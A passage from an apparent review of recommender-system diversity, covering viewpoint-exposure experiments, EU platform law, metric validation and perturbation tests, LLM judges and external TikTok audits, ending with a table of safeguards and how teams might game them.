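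The common formula introduced a further weakness, because a divergence measures how far a list differs from the available articles but not whether a group is over- or under-represented. If minorities make up 20% of the speakers in the available articles, a list in which they make up half scores 0.27 for alternative voices, and a list that leaves them out scores 0.33. Higher scores are better under the critical model, so excluding minorities rates better than giving them half the space. The 2020 version used a ratio, which would give 4 for the first list and 0 for the second. Anyone using the newer version should report the shares as well as the score.

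### Experiments on political exposure

Even a genuine mix of viewpoints may not have the effect its supporters hope for. In the best-known experiment suggesting this, published in 2018, Bail and others paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that conservatives' positions could become more extreme. The original estimates of this shift among Republicans range from 0.11 standard deviations, counting everyone assigned to the bot, to 0.59 for those who fully complied. Democrats showed no significant change.

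Nyhan and others (2023) changed the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 US election. They cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, and posts from opposing sources rose from about 21% to 28% of the feed. This had no measurable effect on polarisation or extreme attitudes, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. But the increase in posts from opposing sources was modest, and many people's opinions may already have been firm so close to an election.

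In a more encouraging experiment, Levy offered people subscriptions to news outlets on Facebook. Those who saw more news from the opposing side became less hostile to the other party, although their political opinions did not change.

Studies of exposure to opposing views may reach different results because their participants saw different kinds of posts. Piccardi and others (2025) tested the effect of hostile posts in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Moving the posts down made participants feel warmer toward the other party, and moving them up made participants feel colder, in each case by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. A feed that meets a viewpoint quota with hostile posts could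 therefore worsen users' feelings about the other party.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five ranking algorithms in a large field experiment that combined surveys with records of what people did on the platform. One recommended posts that challenge political stereotypes (1,391 participants), one called "Diverse" replaced posts about political and social issues (1,433 participants), and another added news to increase people's knowledge.

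Of the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance, three changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. Political knowledge and empathy between groups were among the seven that didn't. With ten outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results, so at least some of the three effects are probably real. The researchers present the result as a fall in polarisation without a loss of engagement. But the algorithms changed quite different things, so the experiment as a whole doesn't isolate the effect of varied viewpoints.

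*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for these mixed results. In its simulations, more varied exposure reduces fragmentation if people move towards the views they encounter, but it can increase polarisation if those views repel them. The model has no parameters fitted to real data, and researchers still dispute how common repulsion is.

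Most of these experiments measure how exposure affects polarisation, which matters most for the deliberative model. Someone who wants citizens to know about the car ban, or wants disabled residents to be heard, could value exposure even if it changes no reader's opinion.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, along with any options for changing them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

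- They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.
- Every year they must assess the systemic risks of their service, including harm to media pluralism, civic discourse and elections, and consider how their recommender systems contribute.
- They must take reasonable measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender system.
- They must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report.
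- They must give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. The detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect in October 2025.

The right to a feed without profiling fits the liberal model because it gives users a choice, but it does not guarantee variety. A chronological feed can be entirely one-sided if the user follows only accounts on one side. The duty to assess risks to pluralism goes further, but the Act doesn't specify which model of democracy a platform should follow.

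None of these duties sets a minimum diversity score. A platform can set its own target to reduce risk, and an auditor can check whether the platform reached it. A published audit may therefore include a diversity target that the platform chose itself.

The closest thing to a numerical target in EU media law is a quota for on-demand video. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires European works to make up at least 30% of a service's catalogue and requires the service to give them prominence. The quota depends only on where the works in the catalogue were made, so a service can meet it regardless of the works' viewpoints or which ones people see.

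A platform that chooses its own measure can choose one that makes its feed look better. The 2024 *RADio* paper found that the same lists had an average calibration score of about 0.6 with broad topics and about 0.8 with detailed ones. A platform could report the lower score, which indicates a closer match to users' interests. Scores also fell when the researchers counted each user's past lists as well as the current one, even for the random recommender, because a larger collection is more likely to include the smaller topics.

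The choice of available articles gives a platform even more room to score well without showing varied viewpoints. If candidate generation has already removed every opponent of the car ban, a list without opponents matches the remaining articles and scores 0 for representation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing the list with something outside the platform, such as other publishers' output or the parties' shares of seats in government. This would reveal the missing opponents, provided that the platform doesn't choose the comparison itself.

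### The case for and against a numerical target

The main argument for a numerical target is that people can check whether a platform has met it. A platform that must only "consider" pluralism can describe almost any feed as adequate, but one that misses a published target has to explain why. Logé (2025) adds, in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, that if a system adjusts variety to each user's past behaviour, someone who has only seen one side will appear to want only that side. A minimum level of variety for every user would keep other views in that person's feed.

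Logé's own proposal shows how an algorithm can meet such a minimum by recommending items with lower predicted ratings. It requires each user's list to reach a set share of the highest intra-list distance (ILD) possible in the catalogue. If the list falls short, the algorithm replaces its least distant item with the most distant one above a minimum predicted rating. When no replacement helps, it lowers the minimum rating and tries again. A minimum rating that starts at 4 out of 5 and is cut by 10% each time falls to 2.9 after three cuts.

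The legal minimum would then make platforms add filler to the feeds of people with narrow tastes. The distances come from patterns in users' ratings, so a mix of cookery and car-repair videos could satisfy the rule without adding any political viewpoints. Logé has not yet tested the method and says the right threshold still has to be found.

A target for viewpoints would avoid the cookery videos, but someone would have to list the viewpoints and assign their shares. A government that did this would be deciding how much space its own critics get. Equal shares would give a fringe party as much room as one with half the vote, and new parties or issues would have no share until someone added them to the list. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that *RADio* scores are not meant as thresholds, and *Democratizing News Recommenders* notes that they have no built-in "good" or "bad".

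These objections have less force when a newsroom sets a target for itself. Its editors can choose a model of democracy, decide what counts as a viewpoint on a particular issue, and read the lists to see whether the articles represent those viewpoints fairly. *D-RDW* (2025) applies part of this approach. It compares news recommenders with target values derived from a chosen mix of articles, instead of treating the top or bottom of each scale as ideal. A regulator can't read the feeds of millions of people on every issue, so requiring platforms to name their measure, comparison and target before they see the results would be safer than imposing one score on all of them.

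## How to design and audit a diversity measure

Naming a measure in advance helps only if the measure is good. A team can work towards a good measure in five steps: state its purpose, choose features that people in that domain notice, validate the metric on real lists, set the trade-off weight by experiment, and keep checking the metric once people start optimizing for it.

### Purpose and features

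Suppose a film service finds that people who watch mostly crime films tend to cancel, and that many of them complain of seeing the same kind of film every week. Its goal could be that each month, people with narrow habits find at least one film they want outside their usual genre, without seeing more films they don't want. This is a better goal than "make the home page more diverse", which is too vague to choose a metric by.

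That sentence rules out catalogue coverage, which doesn't concern individual users, and the ILD of one page, which doesn't cover a month. It also rules out every measure that ignores relevance. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) ask researchers to do this routinely, by stating the human or social goal of a system and connecting the technical work to it.

The team also needs data that can show whether the purpose is met. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit from inside a news platform, warns that logs don't capture all exposure, that clicks only partly indicate attention, and that variety of categories or publishers is not the same as variety of ideology. A team that wants readers to meet opposing views but knows only who published each article needs better labels or a more modest claim.

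Better labels take work to produce. Heitz and colleagues compared eleven open-source toolkits for testing recommenders and found that only two had built-in functions for adding missing features. Their own toolkit can label news articles by sentiment, political party, text complexity and the event they cover. Readers may not notice differences in all of these, and the validation studies of films, recipes and news suggest that findings about what people notice in one domain won't carry over to another.

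### Validation on real lists

To validate a metric, the team shows people pairs of lists that the system produces, with similar relevance but different diversity scores, and asks which list is more varied. In the study by Dokoupil and colleagues, people's answers matched the trade-off weight λ in 62% of pairs. The team would need about 130 independent judgements for an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from a coin toss at the usual 5% threshold, and about 780 if the rate were 55%.

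Several people should judge some of the same pairs, because their agreement with one another indicates how well any metric could match their judgments. That agreement may be low. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed substantially less about the variety of stories than about their quality.

A relevance-aware metric also needs a check on its relevance data, which usually cover a tiny share of the catalogue. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a method that takes datasets in which a small set of users gave feedback on a large share of the items, and compares the ranking of recommenders on those dense data with their ranking on sparse data. A team could do the same for diversity by asking a few hundred users to rate every item in a small catalogue. If the metric ranks systems differently on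 these ratings than on the logs, the logs are too sparse for that metric.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test alters a list in a known way and checks how the score changes. The tester knows in advance whether the score should rise or fall, so the test needs no survey.

The list from the earlier example has three crime films (A1, A2 and A3) and a jazz documentary (B). The table shows what happens to three metrics when a tester inserts an irrelevant item or a duplicate, reorders the list, or changes the labels. Relevance-weighted ILD is the version that divides by the number of pairs. Bold marks a wrong result.

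| Change | The score should | ILD | Dispersion | Relevance-weighted ILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| The toddlers' cartoon replaces A3 | Fall | **0.80** | **0.20** | 0.24 |
| A copy of A1 replaces A3 | Fall | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| A copy of B replaces A3 | Fall | **0.57** | 0 | **0.41** |
| B moves from last place to second | Rise | **0.50** | **0.20** | **0.37** |
| False labels put A3 at distance 1 from everything | Stay the same | **0.80** | 0.20 | **0.61** |
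| False labels do this to A2 and A3 | Stay the same | **0.97** | **0.80** | **0.74** |

ILD fails all four kinds of test. Dispersion detects both duplicates but misses the cartoon, because A1 and A2 are still the closest pair. Relevance-weighted ILD detects the cartoon but fails one of the duplicate tests.

The two duplicates give different results because they change the distances between films differently. A3 was close to A1, so replacing it with a copy of A1 hardly changes the distances. A copy of B is far from both remaining crime films, and this gain outweighs the zero distance between the two copies of B. A tester who tried only the copy of A1 would wrongly conclude that ILD passes the test, so it's safer to copy every item in turn.

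The tester should also start from lists that already contain a duplicate. Mironov and Prokhorenkova word their uniqueness requirement to cover such lists, since real collections often contain repeats. In a list of A1, a copy of A1, A2 and B, replacing A2 with a second copy of A1 lowers ILD from 0.47 to 0.40 but leaves dispersion at 0, so dispersion fails a duplicate test too.

All three metrics fail the reordering test. If people often stop before the end of a list, the team can score the first few places separately. The ILD of the top three items is 0.20 when the documentary is last in the list and 0.60 when it is second.

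Relevance weighting does not protect against false labels. When film A3 is given false labels, the weighted score rises by 65%, slightly more than ILD, because the user wants that film. Dispersion does not rise until a second film also has false labels.

For a real system, the tester can apply each change to a thousand lists and report how often the score moves the wrong way. A few failures with random items are not a concern, since some of those items will happen to suit the user.

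Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, applies similar tests to fairness measures, including artificially inserting items, and finds that researchers propose and use many such measures without analysing their robustness. Rampisela also checks which output gets the best possible score and whether the formula can fail to give a number. ILD gives no number for a list of one item because it divides by zero.

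A measure can pass all these tests and still use features that nobody notices, so they don't replace validation with people.

### Setting the trade-off by experiment

The next step is to assign users at random to several values of λ, including 0 and some small values, and see which does best on the outcome named in the purpose. The team should choose that outcome and the length of the test beforehand. It should also retest the winning value on new users, because the best of several results is usually partly luck. If six values of λ were equally good, the one with the best result would still look about 1.3 standard errors better than average.

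The report should show relevance and diversity for every value of λ tested, since a single point can mislead. Suppose the old re-ranker has an nDCG of 0.40 and an ILD of 0.60, and a new one has 0.36 and 0.70. If the old one reaches 0.38 and 0.70 at a higher λ, the new one is worse, even if its added diversity seemed worth the lost relevance. Rampisela's thesis develops this idea for fairness and relevance. It works out the best available combinations of the two, known as the Pareto frontier, and scores each recommender by its distance from them.

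Averages over all users can hide opposite effects. In the MovieLens experiment by Sun and colleagues, the broad row led people with varied habits to save fewer films later and people with narrow habits to save more, by almost the same amount. The two groups were about the same size, so the overall average would show almost no effect. The team should define such groups from behaviour recorded before the test, because the change being tested can alter behaviour.

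Some designers let users choose whether to see more diverse recommendations. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) tested an interface with a switch for more diverse ranking. People clicked on 62.07% of recommendations in the diverse mode and 65.37% in the standard one, and the researchers conclude that diversity works best as an option users control. But people chose when to switch, so the two rates may come from different people or moods. Click rates also don't measure whether the extra variety was worth having.

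### Why short experiments can mislead

A change to a recommender system can raise the number of users for weeks and then lower it permanently. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows this with a mathematical model in which some kinds of user are more likely to return than others.

In an invented example, 100 casual viewers and 100 regular viewers join a service each week. Half of the casual viewers and 90% of the regular ones return from one week to the next, so their numbers settle at 200 and 1,000. A new ranking then raises the casual viewers' return rate to 60% and lowers the regular viewers' rate to 89%.

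| | Casual | Regular | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| After one week | 220 | 990 | 1,210 |
| After six weeks | 248 | 954 | 1,202 |
| In the long run | 250 | 909 | 1,159 |

A six-week experiment would show growth. The gain among casual viewers comes quickly because most of them soon leave anyway, while the loss among regular viewers builds up over months.

Effects can also fade after an experiment ends. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a field experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify that had large effects on how many podcasts people followed and how varied those podcasts were. These effects shrank quickly afterward, and some disappeared. A team that wants lasting changes in taste therefore has to keep measuring after the treatment stops.

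Long tests are hard to run on a product that keeps changing. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) calls them infeasible because of possible business changes and competitors' influence. A platform can partly address this with a long-running control group. It keeps a small random share of users on a feed without any of the diversity changes, perhaps for a year, and compares them with everyone else. This measures the combined effect of many small launches.

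Such a group has to be large. The same paper cites a video platform that improved retention by only 0.053% to 0.063%. If half of all users return and the effect is 0.05 percentage points, a test needs about 16 million people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a control group of a million and a much larger remainder, a test can detect a difference of about 0.14 points.

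### Watching for drift

Validation shows that a metric matched people's judgements before anyone optimised for it. Once the metric is a target, the team should repeat the validation regularly on current lists. Between validations, it can look for problems with two checks that take less work.

The easier of the two is a random baseline, which is the average score of random lists of the same length drawn from the same candidates. Choosing four of the five items in the crime example at random gives an average ILD of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the sensible list. Reporting the baseline beside the score would show that the sensible list scores below chance on ILD. On relevance-weighted ILD, random lists average 0.24 and the sensible list scores 0.37. Scores are hard to interpret without a baseline because, as Bellogín and colleagues note, the choice of items to include in a test can change measured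 values by orders of magnitude.

The other check is a held-out metric, which the team reports but never optimises or uses to choose between versions. If the optimised metric rises and the held-out one falls, something has probably gone wrong. The held-out metric has to fail different tests from the optimised one. Adding the cartoon to the list raises ILD but lowers relevance-weighted ILD, so the team can detect the problem by comparing the two. Adding the copy of B raises both, so the team needs dispersion to detect the problem.

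The diversity of what users choose can also serve as a held-out measure. *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2023) measures diversity separately for the items users saw and the items they selected. The system directly controls how varied its lists are, but more variety among the selections indicates that users accepted at least some of the added variety.

### Asking about variety and unwanted items separately

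If a survey's only question is "How varied were your recommendations?", a recommender can score well by adding filler, because people may count irrelevant items as variety. The survey should also include a question about how many of the items respondents would rather not have seen. If both answers rise, some of the added variety is probably filler. Some people take "diverse" to mean "new to me", so a third question could cover how much the items differ from their past choices.

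Zhou and colleagues used separate sets of questions for perceived diversity, novelty and accuracy. The sets had reliability scores of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.93 out of 1, meaning each person answered the questions within a set consistently. But people could still be consistently mistaking irrelevance for variety. To check, the team can show a random part of the sample a list with the cartoon added. If that group reports more variety than the rest, the team can use the difference to judge how much of a rise to attribute to filler.

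What people say can also differ from what they do. In the MovieLens experiment, people with varied habits reported slightly higher satisfaction with the broad row than without it (3.66 against 3.50 out of 5), but later saved fewer films.

### Language models as judges

Surveys are slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge recommendations. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Spotify with 47 users. GPT-4.1 summarised each person's last 90 days of listening, then judged whether recommended episodes suited that person. It agreed with the users on 75% of 277 judgements. When comparing two whole lists, it agreed with them in 66% of cases, while a simple text-similarity method agreed in 51%.

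The 75% agreement overstates how well the model judged episodes. In 17% of all cases, the model approved an episode that the user rejected. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well it separated suitable from unsuitable episodes, was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no decisions, users approved about 72% of the episodes, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them about 72% of the time. The model would also have approved about three-fifths of the episodes they rejected.

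LLM judges are often too generous. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human judges of search results. In yes-or-no judgements, the models rated relevance too high in 19% to 45% of cases and too low in 2% to 11%. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. When choosing between two passages, they changed their answer in 24% to 45% of pairs if the order was swapped, though their consistent choices were right at least 85% of the time. Larger models may do better.

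This leniency can undo relevance weighting. If a judge gives the toddlers' cartoon a relevance of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the weighted ILD of the list that contains it rises from 0.24 to 0.44. The original list's weighted ILD is 0.37, so the metric passes the test when the cartoon's relevance is 0.05 but fails when it is 0.5.

There is less evidence on how well models judge variety itself. In the short-story study, the model agreed with the human consensus on variety slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. This comparison favors the model because a consensus averages out individual quirks, and the result may not apply to feeds. Serendipity seems harder to judge. In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), the best method's correlation with users' own answers was only a little over 0.2.

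The judge's instructions can also give it the same faults as a formula. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model to give a list the full 4 points for novelty if at least half of its items are little known, so a list of obscure films that the user would hate gets full marks. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) counters leniency by telling the model to reject by default. But its judge scores each item separately, so ten near-copies of a film the user wants would all pass.

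Before relying on an LLM judge, a team should check how far its ratings are from users' own and whether both sets of ratings put recommenders in the same order. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) measures both. A judge that rates everything one point higher than users do would fail the first check but pass the second. Which check matters more depends on how the judge will be used. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found a positive bias in its judge's ratings. It still considered the judge usable for comparing systems on nDCG, but not on the share of relevant results in the top ten.

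Agreement on the order can mislead. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that agreement is easy to achieve when the systems differ greatly in quality, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart, which are the ones a team usually has to choose between.

Training an automated judge on human labels can improve its agreement with people. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), classifiers trained on human judgements for each search topic reached an agreement of 0.81 to 0.88 with people, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for prompted language models. This approach saves less work than prompting because people have to supply the labels.

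Developers would still optimize for the scores of a more accurate judge. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) uses Goodhart's law to predict that agreement between language models and people will weaken as developers build models similar to the judge into the ranking systems it evaluates.

### What outside auditors can see

Auditors outside a platform can collect data in several ways, and each leaves something out.

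| Source | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the feed responds to chosen behaviour | Whether a real person would want the items |
| Donated user data | What real people watched | What they would have seen had they behaved differently |
| Public data interface | What content is on the platform | What the system recommends to whom |
| The platform's internal data | Candidates, predicted relevance and past experiments, if the platform shares them | Anything the platform doesn't log |

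*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily auditors can lose their test accounts. The team spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that they couldn't run the audit.

They also found that when two accounts behaved identically, their videos' hashtags were only about 10% similar. An auditor therefore has to show that any difference between two accounts exceeds this ordinary variation. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reduces the problem by cloning accounts on TikTok's mobile app, so that the copies share a history before the auditor uses a control such as "Not Interested" on some of them.

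The choice of metric matters as much in an external audit as it does inside the platform. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries. When they measured similarity by the share of hashtags that videos had in common, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds from two American accounts. When they counted videos as similar if even one hashtag matched, fully or partially, the similarity between countries was around 65%, compared with 80% to 90% between American accounts.

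Donated records can be incomplete. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their test accounts' data under European privacy law, the viewing history was almost exactly right, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They saw the same gap for ordinary accounts that used only the website.

### An audit of TikTok's feed

Baumann, Arora and colleagues measured how variety changes as a feed learns a user's interests (*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, 2025). Between June and August 2024, they ran 42 automated accounts that appeared to be in the United States. Each account simulated an interest in gaming, food or both, and watched about 3,000 videos over roughly a week.

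A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether the video matched the account's interest. If it did, the account liked the video, watched it again up to three times and followed its creator. If not, the account moved on after 5% to 10% of the video.

| Interest | Videos before the feed responded, on average | Share of videos matching the interest | Correlation between that share and hashtag variety |
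|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% | −0.92 |
| Food | 140 | 52% | −0.80 |
| Both | 93 | 67% | −0.71 |

Hashtag variety is the number of different hashtags an account encountered divided by the total number it encountered. Accounts whose feeds matched their interests more closely tended to encounter less variety. Yet at least about a third of the feed didn't match, which Baumann and colleagues take as a sign that TikTok balances personalisation with variety.

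The speed of the response is the most reliable result, because it compares each feed with its own starting point. The correlations are less informative. Gaming videos tend to share hashtags, so a feed with more gaming videos will have fewer different hashtags almost by definition. Each correlation is also based on 12 or 14 accounts (the paper gives both numbers), so the true value of the correlation reported as −0.71 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.25. Hashtag variety falls as any account watches more videos, because the total number of hashtags keeps growing while new ones become rarer, so a decline over a week doesn't show that a feed is narrowing.

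The audit had no neutral comparison because TikTok removed the accounts that Baumann and colleagues tried to run without any interests. It is also impossible to tell whether the unmatched third was welcome variety or filler, because an automated account has no tastes beyond its instructions. A person might also tire of gaming videos after the first hundred, whereas these accounts responded positively to every one.

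An audit's result depends heavily on which interest it tests. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), which used accounts with more contentious interests, videos on the chosen topic made up 39% of the feed for US politics, 5% for the flat-earth theory, 1% for vaccination and less than 0.1% for climate change. An auditor who tested only gaming would conclude that the feed closely follows users' interests, while one who tested only climate change would conclude that it hardly follows them at all.

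### Current practice, costs and ways round the safeguards

Most published research uses few of these checks. In a review of evaluation-focused studies from 2017 to 2022, cited by Said and colleagues, 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of work on calibration, 88% of the studies used only past data or simulations, 8% asked users, and one paper ran a live experiment. Limited tools are part of the reason. Of the eleven toolkits Heitz and colleagues compared, six offered metrics beyond accuracy and one supported live tests.

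Tests on past data have the advantage that other researchers can repeat them, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) stresses. User studies, by contrast, are usually small and short. But repeating a test doesn't make it valid. Said and colleagues also report that different toolkits can give significantly different results for the same algorithm.

The other safeguards have costs as well, and a team under pressure to show progress could game any of them.

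| Safeguard | Main cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation tests | Engineers' time | Penalise exact copies, which the test uses, but not near-copies |
| Random baseline | Very little | Draw the random lists from an unusually uniform pool |
| Trade-off curves | Many versions to run, some of them bad for users | Compare with a badly tuned rival |
| Held-out metric | Giving up a metric that might have improved the feed | Quietly drop versions that do badly on it |
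| Results by group | Larger samples | Choose the groups after seeing the results |
| Surveys | Users' patience | Ask only people who still use the service |
| Control group | An older feed for some users | Restart the group after a bad year |
| Language model as judge | Human labels to check it | Write item descriptions that suit the model |
| Outside audit | Months of work that may soon be out of date | Recognise test accounts and show them a different feed |

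The table lists tricks that are possible, but none of these sources shows a platform serving auditors a special feed. Most of the tricks work only if the people who want the score to rise also control the checks. A platform can give the checks to a separate team, which fixes the user groups in advance and keeps some of the perturbations and the held-out metric to itself. Engineers then learn less from each failure, because they don't always find out why a version did badly.
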